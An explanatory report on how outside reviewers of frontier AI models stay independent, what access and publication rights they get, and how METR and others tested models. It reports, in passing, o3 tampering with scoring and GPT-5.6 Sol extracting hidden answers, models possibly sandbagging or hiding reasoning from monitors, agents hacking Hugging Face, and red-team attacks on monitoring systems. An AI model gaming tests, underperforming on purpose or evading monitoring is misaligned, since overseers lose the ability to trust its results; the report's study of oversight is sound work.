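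A second experiment tested whether people can set such a bias aside when they have a reason to. Moore and colleagues put 112 members of the public into groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an adviser for each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately told the researchers what they thought the company was worth. They earned a bonus if their estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million valuation given by a panel of professors. The sellers' advisers' estimates averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers' averaged $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers were on average $4.2 million below the panel's valuation, but they thought their role had lowered their estimates by only about $130,000.

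Some advisers got a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some the chance of further work. The type of payment made no significant difference to their private estimates. In a third experiment, everyone got a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well the advisers knew their clients. Advisers who never met the client showed less than half as much bias as the rest, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

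Money and friendship may still matter. The second experiment had only about nine advisers for each combination of side and pay scheme, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The advisers also knew that they were supposed to take a side, whereas a reviewer of AI systems is supposed to be neutral. Still, the experiments suggest that neither a flat fee nor a sincere wish to be accurate removes the bias. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. In the third experiment, 57% of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors, but only 25% were.

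The bias may also grow over the years. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for how professionals become compromised without noticing. For example, an auditor who accepts one doubtful figure this year will find it awkward to reject a slightly worse one next year.

The standard case is Arthur Andersen, the firm that the auditors in the first experiment had recently left. Andersen audited the energy company Enron, and in 2000 it earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. The following February, Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron because of its risky accounting. They noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and kept it as a client. Enron went bankrupt that December, after admitting that it had overstated its profits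 by hundreds of millions of dollars. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but by then Andersen had almost ceased to exist.

Enron supplied less than 1% of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Andersen, so its fees would have been well within a 15% limit on one client's share of the whole firm's revenue. The fees mattered far more to the Houston partners who handled the account. An AI reviewer should therefore report what share of income comes from the developer, for both the review team and the whole organisation.

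### AEF-1 and the open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes it as a set of "minimum operating conditions", with questions about the circumstances of the review and about conflicts of interest. METR and SecureBio both helped to write it. SecureBio describes how it meets the standard in five areas:

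- **Access and resources.** SecureBio asks for a version close to the one the public will get and another without safeguards, and it tells readers if its access was inadequate.
- **Conflicts of interest.** It asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others, and it discloses which. It refuses any funding that depends on the results, and gives developers no organisational or financial control over its work.
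- **Control of the analysis.** It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions.
- **Transparency.** It reports which tests it ran, on which version of the model, and with which settings.
- **Sensitive information.** It withholds dangerous details and trade secrets, and indicates whether the gaps affect its conclusions.

A reviewer can apparently take a developer's money and still meet AEF-1, provided the reviewer discloses it and the findings don't affect the amount.

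AEF-1 also advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five with its Astra model, and that SecureBio got four. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and published the shortfall, which let readers give the result less weight.

The open letter is stricter about business ties. More than 100 AI researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed it on September 18, 2026, calling for reviewers inside AI companies to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes three minimum conditions for the organisations that do this work:

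1. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them.
2. They should have no other significant commercial business with those companies.
3. They should accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings.

The second condition rules out a tie that reviewers only have to disclose under AEF-1, at least as SecureBio applies it. Congress took a similar step after Enron by barring auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. But the letter's conditions still let the developer pay for the review itself, and none of them covers a reviewer who hopes for a job or relies on free access. The word "significant" is also open to interpretation.

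Governments have been less specific. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that evaluators at least signal potential conflicts of interest. In June 2026, the European Commission was still asking experts, in its *Call for participants*, what independence should require of outside reviewers under the EU's code of practice.

### How real reviewers compare

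METR's payment policy supports its independence. It accepts no compensation for its evaluations, and The Straits Times reports that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. But it accepts model access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that free computing and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain a "cordial relationship" with AI companies. If a developer cut METR off, METR would lose resources for its research and engineering as well as the chance to do the next review. It could show the size of that support by publishing the market price of the tokens it receives.

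METR's personal ties are harder to assess. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions hiring an economist whose most recent job was as a data scientist at OpenAI. Such a hire could make METR a tougher reviewer, since a former employee may know what OpenAI tends to leave out. Past employment is more worrying when the person still owns shares or would be judging their own work.

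Accenture, the consulting company that Anthropic chose as its first embedded reviewer, has almost the opposite problem. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

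This looks like a clear breach of the letter's second condition. Accenture helps other businesses adopt Anthropic's tools, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could cost Accenture sales too. NPR notes that the companies' press releases did not address the conflict. Accenture earns about $70 billion a year and could easily survive losing the evaluation work, but Faculty's team might not, much like Andersen's partners in Houston. Accenture could at least publish the value of its other business with Anthropic and prevent the people who run that business from influencing the reviewers' pay and promotions.

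OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. That satisfies the letter's third condition, but a reviewer on a flat fee may still want to be invited back. A start-up may also hope that OpenAI will buy it, which could be worth much more than the fee. Zvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded reviewers, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may have wanted to stay independent or expected to become worth more, but either way its shareholders now have an idea of what OpenAI might pay.

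Some companies that rank AI models have similar business ties. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns about firms that test models on secret questions while doing business with the models' developers.

Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI avoid most of these commercial ties because they are funded by taxpayers, though their staff may still hope for better-paid jobs at the companies they test. Their main problem is political, since a government that wants its AI industry to grow may not welcome a report that delays a launch. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave the companies alone. The institutes also rely on developers for access, but governments have more leverage than METR does. In June 2026, Hashim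 reports, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet.

### The case for accepting ties

Strict rules on independence could leave few qualified reviewers. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working at a developer or with its staff. Suppose there are 40 qualified people, and an organiser excludes everyone with a past job at the developer, a close friend there, a shared donor or a previous contract. If each rule independently removed 30% of the pool, about 10 would be left. In practice the exclusions would overlap, so somewhat more would remain, but they would probably be the people who know the developer least.

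Losing that knowledge could do more harm than the bias. If a well-connected expert would spot a dangerous flaw 60% of the time, and a stranger would spot it 30% of the time and always report it, the expert is the better choice unless they play down more than half of what they find. In the auditing experiment, working for the company reduced the auditors' objections from 79% of cases to 71%, a drop of only about a tenth. Real clients can have much more influence than an imaginary one, as the false pollution readings in Gujarat showed. Even so, a modest bias can be worth accepting to get a reviewer who knows where to look.

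Refusing payment also has drawbacks. An unpaid reviewer needs donors, who may own shares in AI companies or want alarming results. In late 2025 METR was seeking about $15 million, split roughly evenly among its three main lines of work. Anthropic's $1 billion would be at least $200 million a year, which could pay for far more testing. If only unpaid reviews counted as independent, a university team without a wealthy backer couldn't afford to take part. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model".

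Anthropic also argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate models. This is plausible, because someone who has never seen a company connect a model to its payroll system may not think to test what happens when the model makes a mistake there.

These are good reasons to pay reviewers and to accept former employees. They do much less to justify using reviewers who hold equity, because people don't learn how to test a model by owning shares in its developer. They don't fully justify Accenture's dual role either. Anthropic could ask Accenture how businesses use Claude, and an organisation with nothing to sell could then design the tests and write the report.

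### What disclosure can fix

Disclosing a tie is easy, but it can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when the estimators didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. The estimators who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough, and ended up worse off than those who didn't know. The researchers suspect that the advisers felt freer to exaggerate once the estimators had been warned.

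People who review AI systems have reputations to protect, so they may be less tempted to slant their conclusions than people playing a game with coins. The organiser of a review can also respond to a disclosure by choosing someone else, which the estimators in the game couldn't do. Reviewers should therefore disclose their ties before the organiser chooses one. If readers learn of a tie only from a line at the end of the finished report, they have to guess how far it shifted the conclusion, and they will probably underestimate it.

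Disclosing reviewers' past jobs is usually enough, provided nobody reviews their own work. Disclosing donors also works well, unless one of them could shut the reviewer down. So does disclosing reviewers' initial views about risk, since readers can compare them with the conclusion. Disclosing a flat fee helps less because readers can see the amount but not its effect on the review, so the organiser should also have someone else re-check part of the work.

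Disclosure isn't enough when a reviewer's pay depends on the findings, or when the reviewer owns shares in the developer, has a large joint business with it or is currently discussing a job there. The reviewer should end the tie before starting, or the organiser should pick somebody else. Disclosure also doesn't help with dangers that nobody on the team has thought of. A second reviewer from a different field is needed for those.

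Reviewers can't end their dependence on continued access by themselves, because the developer decides who gets access. The developer could promise a reviewer 20 business days of access to each of its next three models, whatever the first report concludes. It should publish the promise, so outsiders would notice if it cut the reviewer off after a bad result.

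## Agreeing what reviewers may see and publish

A developer that promises a reviewer 20 business days of access still has to agree with the reviewer on what they will see in that time and may publish afterwards. They should put this agreement in writing before the work begins, because a reviewer who has already finished a report is in a weak position to negotiate.

What reviewers can see limits what they can conclude. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. In the ordinary chat window, the model refuses to answer. This shows the safeguards withstood the reviewer's attempts, but the model may still be able to answer. The reviewer then gets a helpful-only version, which answers but makes mistakes. The mistakes may reflect the limits of the model's ability, or it may be underperforming on purpose. Its reasoning traces could help the reviewer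 tell which, because they may include a plan to leave out a step.

Reasoning traces help only if they reflect the model's actual reasoning. If the developer penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the model may have learned to hide it, and the reviewer would need the training records to find out. The records might also show that the developer removed virology papers from the training data. An attacker who could retrain the model might then put that knowledge back. Staff interviews can reveal things that aren't in any document, for example that someone saw the model do far better last month with different tools.

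### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the reviewer sends prompts and reads the outputs. Access to helpful-only versions, earlier checkpoints and reasoning traces also counts as black-box, because the reviewer still sees only text. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. It also lets the reviewer fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access gives the reviewer full access to the model, including its activations, which are the numbers that pass through the network as it runs.

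Charnock and colleagues combine these with information and time to define three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Topics included in and excluded from the training data, statements about internal test results, details of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
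| AL2 | Grey-box | Detailed test methods, settings for tools | At least 20 business days | A big jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | A breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A launch decision that depends on the result |

Deeper access can save time. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, a reviewer who asks 1,000 times has only a 63% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the reviewer can calculate the odds of that exact answer without waiting for it to appear. But one kind of access can't fully replace another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find with black-box access, even for someone who has the full training data.

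The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside reviewers "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum under the code, though they accept that the code is open to other readings. The code also treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, and many reviews have been shorter. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1. Reviewers with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. But a longer review may delay the launch, and if the developer keeps changing the model, reviewers can spend a month on a version quite unlike the one it releases.

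### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* grades reviews by how confident readers can be in the conclusion. The lowest of its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) covers a single AI system. Higher levels cover more of the company, because a developer's risks also depend on factors such as its security and unreleased models.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
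|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly black-box | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews | The developer's test results hold up, and it followed its own release rules | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
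| AAL-3, high | Years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | The company has done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company is complying, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

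*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Published in January 2026, it described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. It guessed that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. The costs are also loose estimates. An AAL-1 auditor largely relies on what the company says about itself, so a review at that level should do little to reassure a reader who suspects the developer of lying.

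The two sets of levels don't match exactly, even though the papers appeared in the same month and share two authors. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes logits, the raw scores behind log-probabilities, at its lowest level, while Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box access, which starts at AL2. A contract should therefore list each thing the reviewer will get rather than just name a level.

### Two METR tests, fourteen months apart

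METR tested OpenAI's o3 shortly before its release in April 2025. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that the work spanned 15 days and that OpenAI shared some of its own test results. METR put o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, meaning it could complete about half of the tasks that take a person that long. METR also caught o3 cheating on a task to speed up a program, where it tampered with the scoring in five of 24 runs.

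TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's caveats about its testing of o3. METR tested the model in a relatively short time, used only simple harnesses, and expected that more effort would produce higher scores. It saw no signs of sandbagging in o3's outputs but, according to OpenAI, such signs would not necessarily appear there. Detecting sandbagging reliably would probably require looking at the model's internal reasoning.

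By June 2026, METR had much more to work with. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists access to the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, the raw reasoning, a guide to OpenAI's own harness, and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. It still couldn't produce a reliable figure, because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats such runs:

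| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given, as the tests are unreliable in this range |

The interval for discarded runs is from under two working days to over five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. Deeper access couldn't fix tasks that the model had learned to cheat on, so METR had to rely on the developer's evidence.

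OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI was catching them. But if a later model appears to behave better, it may only have learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR thinks outsiders can't rule this out with an ordinary test of the model before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### The contract terms OpenAI published

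Contracts between developers and reviewers are rarely public. In November 2025, however, OpenAI published excerpts from its own.

**What is confidential.** Almost everything the reviewer learns about OpenAI through the work is confidential, including its technology, research and finances. The reviewer's own results, all outputs of unreleased models, and the terms of the agreement are also confidential. The reviewer may use information that is already public, that they had before, or that they properly got from someone else.

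A model counts as unreleased if OpenAI has not released that particular version by the date the reviewer wants to publish. OpenAI doesn't release helpful-only versions to the public, so their outputs remain confidential even after launch, though they may be the best evidence of what the model can do.

**Who approves publication.** Reviewers may use their work in non-commercial research and publications, but they must first submit it to OpenAI and get written approval. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpts don't limit OpenAI to those two grounds or set a deadline for its response. A developer with similar terms could block an unwelcome finding by calling it inaccurate, or delay it by taking months to reply.

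Confidentiality lasts two years from disclosure, but trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. AI can advance a lot in two years. Even METR's lowest estimate for Sol was more than seven times its estimate for o3 fourteen months earlier, although METR had changed its set of tasks in between.

**Exceptions.** A reviewer may disclose what a law or court order requires, but must first try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts allows a reviewer who finds a serious danger to warn the public or a regulator on their own initiative, though other parts of the contracts might.

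The excerpts seem to come from more than one agreement, since one refers to a "Supplier" and another to a "Researcher". The "Researcher" excerpt exempts from confidentiality non-commercial publications about the publicly available version of a model, while the "Supplier" excerpt requires approval for any publication. Two reviewers of the same model could therefore have different rights to publish.

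OpenAI appears to have used these powers lightly with METR. Its legal and communications teams had to approve the Sol report, but both sides understood informally that the teams were checking for confidential information and not judging the conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of this review. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. An informal understanding gives reviewers little protection when their findings are bad, because that is when the developer has the most reason to abandon it.

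### How METR's Frontier Risk Report worked

METR got better terms from the four companies covered by its Frontier Risk Report. METR describes the procedure:

1. Besides access to its internal models, each company gave METR their raw reasoning and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. A company could silently withdraw at any point before it approved any of this information for publication.
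4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made small changes in response to comments, but the companies had no right to approve the text.

The right to withdraw silently could make the industry look safer than it is. A company that expected poor results could withdraw, and readers would see results only for the companies that stayed. They can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

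METR also admits that it was somewhat lenient with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions and mentioned them only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the text doesn't note where companies removed some interesting supporting details. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. Disclosing this makes the report more useful, because readers know that it may understate the differences between companies.

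*Total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence post by a METR employee who ran the process, describes how limits on what METR could ask and discuss made the work harder. Each question to the companies needed an obvious connection to the risk that AI systems would escape human control. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about any doors that might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints.

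Lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers. For months, only a tiny group within METR could discuss all the evidence. When the companies settled the redactions and the group could talk to more colleagues, many new considerations came up. Secrecy had excluded people who might have noticed mistakes while METR could still ask more questions.

### The October 2026 negotiations

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside reviewers should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Two people who spoke anonymously to Reuters said that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what reviewers could publish. One of them said that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed.

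Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said reviewers it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new reviewers' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let reviewers disclose whether it had made major redactions.

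OpenAI's position would improve on the terms it published in 2025, which required written approval for any publication. Anthropic's distinction is harder to defend. A new reviewer may well make more factual mistakes, but Anthropic could correct those by commenting on a draft. A right of approval also gives Anthropic power over the reviewer's conclusions, and new reviewers are probably the least able to resist that power.

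Few outside rules guided the talks. The White House had just persuaded leading AI executives to sign an accord that listed independent evaluation among four safety measures, but it did not bind the developers or specify how the evaluations should work. In their open letter, the reviewers asked for control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The letter had more than 200 signatures by October, but it did not bind the developers either.

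### Why developers want secrecy

Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and transcripts of biology tests can contain dangerous instructions. A reviewer who moves between companies may unintentionally carry useful ideas to a competitor. Reviewers are also targets. In August 2026, METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later systematically probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

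Some secrecy also helps reviewers. METR thinks developers should be able to share technical details without having them published. A developer would probably answer fewer questions if it expected every answer to become public.

Reviewers can reduce the risk of leaks. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives unreleased models animal codenames such as "playful-panda". Only researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's output, and new staff practise deflecting awkward questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest making accounts expire automatically, logging everything a reviewer opens, and letting reviewers inspect a model through the developer's own servers so that the weights never leave. They think existing safeguards make AL2 practical now. They may be right, but when they wrote, nobody had tried white-box review on a closed model, and they don't measure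 how often reviewers leak.

These arguments justify hiding a training method or a recipe for a virus, but not letting a developer change a reviewer's statement that a model is dangerous, which reveals no trade secret. Most disputes will concern information that falls between these two cases. One person told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information reviewers need to judge a model's risk. For example, if a developer has found a training method that makes models more capable but also more deceptive, a report can't fully explain the danger without describing the method.

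### What readers can conclude from hidden evidence

Readers who can't see the evidence can trust a reviewer's conclusion only as much as they trust the reviewer. That trust depends partly on how much control the developer had over the report.

In the earlier example of a reviewer who passes 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, a favourable report should make an undecided reader 75% confident that the model is safe. If there was only one review, this holds even if the developer could have blocked a bad report, because blocking bad reports doesn't change how often favourable ones appear. But if the developer announced the review and no report ever appears, the reader should be about 88% confident that the model is dangerous. The real figure would be lower, since reports can also go missing for innocent reasons. If the developer never announced the review, nobody will notice that the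 report is missing.

Published reports are less trustworthy when the developer controls their wording than when it controls only whether they appear. If the developer could get half of all unfavourable reports softened into favourable ones, readers should be only 59% confident in a favourable report's conclusion. Developers should therefore announce reviews before they start, and reviewers should resist changes to their conclusions more firmly than changes to the supporting details.

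Reviewers can soften a report even when the developer has no formal right to approve it. METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents set off a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters reports that the two organisations edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings, but said that fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents had influenced their drafting, editing and redactions.

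Redactions are less worrying when a reviewer has read the document both with and without them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave METR both versions of its drafts, so METR could judge whether the cuts would mislead the public. When METR updated its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it published both versions of the review, with an appendix explaining how they differed.

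### What a report should disclose

Even a heavily redacted report can be useful if it states:

- which questions the reviewer answered, and which they left out
- which versions of the model they tested, and for how many business days
- what else they saw, and what they asked for but didn't get
- which conclusions depend on information from the developer that they couldn't check
- whether the developer could edit, delay or block the report
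- what kinds of information the developer removed, and whether any of it mattered to the conclusions
- what else the reviewer changed after hearing from the developer, including the tone

METR's Frontier Risk Report says in one sentence near the top that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is helpful, but readers have to accept METR's view of what was important. They learn more from a list of what is missing. For example, after METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR explained that the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none affected the conclusions.

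A complete statement can still be short:

> We tested the final model and a version without safeguards for 12 business days. We read the model's reasoning, but the developer refused our request for its training records. Our conclusion about biology rests on our own tests, while our conclusion about sabotage relies partly on incident reports that we could not verify. The developer could remove trade secrets and hazardous details from this report, but could not change or block our conclusions. It removed two passages about training methods, neither of which affects our conclusions. We made no other changes at its request.

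The contract should also name someone to settle disputes over redactions. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests an arbitrator, and proposes giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. If the developer publishes only a summary, the auditor would confirm that it is fair. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against the developer. The contract could give the developer ten business days to request redactions, after which the reviewer may publish, so that the developer can't block a report by never replying.

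## Placing reviewers inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the first step of his plan was to let outside reviewers work inside the companies. The same day, Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow and promised reviewers "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Both companies were under pressure after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that summer and a researcher resigned from Anthropic with dire warnings about where the technology was heading.

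Two months later, six METR employees had desks at Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations. The two companies' terms differ, so "embedded reviewer" means something quite different at each.

### What reviewers learn by staying

Reviewers who work inside the company can learn about things that visiting reviewers might not know to ask for, often because an employee mentions them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots."

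METR's study of the pace of Anthropic's research shows how much internal evidence can matter. The study was separate from the new placements but used similar material. Between August 12 and October 29, METR examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

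Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration at Anthropic. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are also consistent with progress having jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. METR's team had not expected much acceleration. METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. On this question, METR's opinion deserves more trust than what Anthropic had told the public.

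Readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on faith, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for reaching them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of Anthropic's speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

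Inside information can also mislead reviewers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and because a speedup for individual employees is not the same as a speedup for the whole company.

Reviewers can learn a lot from shorter stays if the question is narrow. METR's *Updates* lists an exercise published in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI for a similar exercise from July 21 to August 11. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they too found several weaknesses. The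 two reviewers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which only a broad summary is public. OpenAI later said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. They could have done so fairly easily if they had still been there.

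### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the way regulators supervise large banks. A big bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners in its offices to spot dangerous behaviour before it harms the public. AI developers also know more about their own risks than outsiders do, and placing reviewers inside the company is a sensible way to reduce that advantage.

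The comparison with bank examiners fails because METR has less power over Anthropic than examiners have over a bank. A bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change what it does. Anthropic picked METR, which can publish a warning but can't make anyone act on it. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. Some critics cited in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* instead compare the arrangement to the conflicts of interest in private accounting, and think only state regulation will be enough.

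Bank examiners' findings about a particular bank are normally confidential, so the public relies on the regulator to act on them. METR has no power to enforce anything, so its right to tell the public what it finds matters a great deal.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement on October 15, 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of reviewer.

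SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where reviewers investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. It previously published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. The drawback is that SecureBio must deliver its findings while Anthropic can still block their publication and is still deciding whether to grant the extra access and freedom.

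Reviewers in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the reviewers can challenge them publicly. Reviewers in the top tier have similar publication rights, plus access like an employee's. Only METR has reached this tier. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, which has extensive commercial ties to it, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

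The six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae reports that staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for three categories:

- customer data
- information covered by legal privilege
- details of the models' architecture

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that it defined in advance. It can't add a new category later to suppress an embarrassing finding. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms are an improvement on the contracts OpenAI published in 2025.

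Withholding details of a model's architecture from reviewers could still cause problems. Today's models mostly reason in words that people can read, but a developer could build one that reasons mainly in strings of numbers, which would be much harder to monitor. That design choice is part of the architecture, so reviewers might not be told about it. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the reviewers may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when it judges that the stakes justify it.

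METR had set out its own terms the day before, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Its proposal is about the risk of losing control of AI systems and has three parts. Reviewers would examine a developer's internal incidents and consider whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. They would also assess whether agents used inside the company could do serious harm undetected, and measure how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research.

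### OpenAI's four agreements

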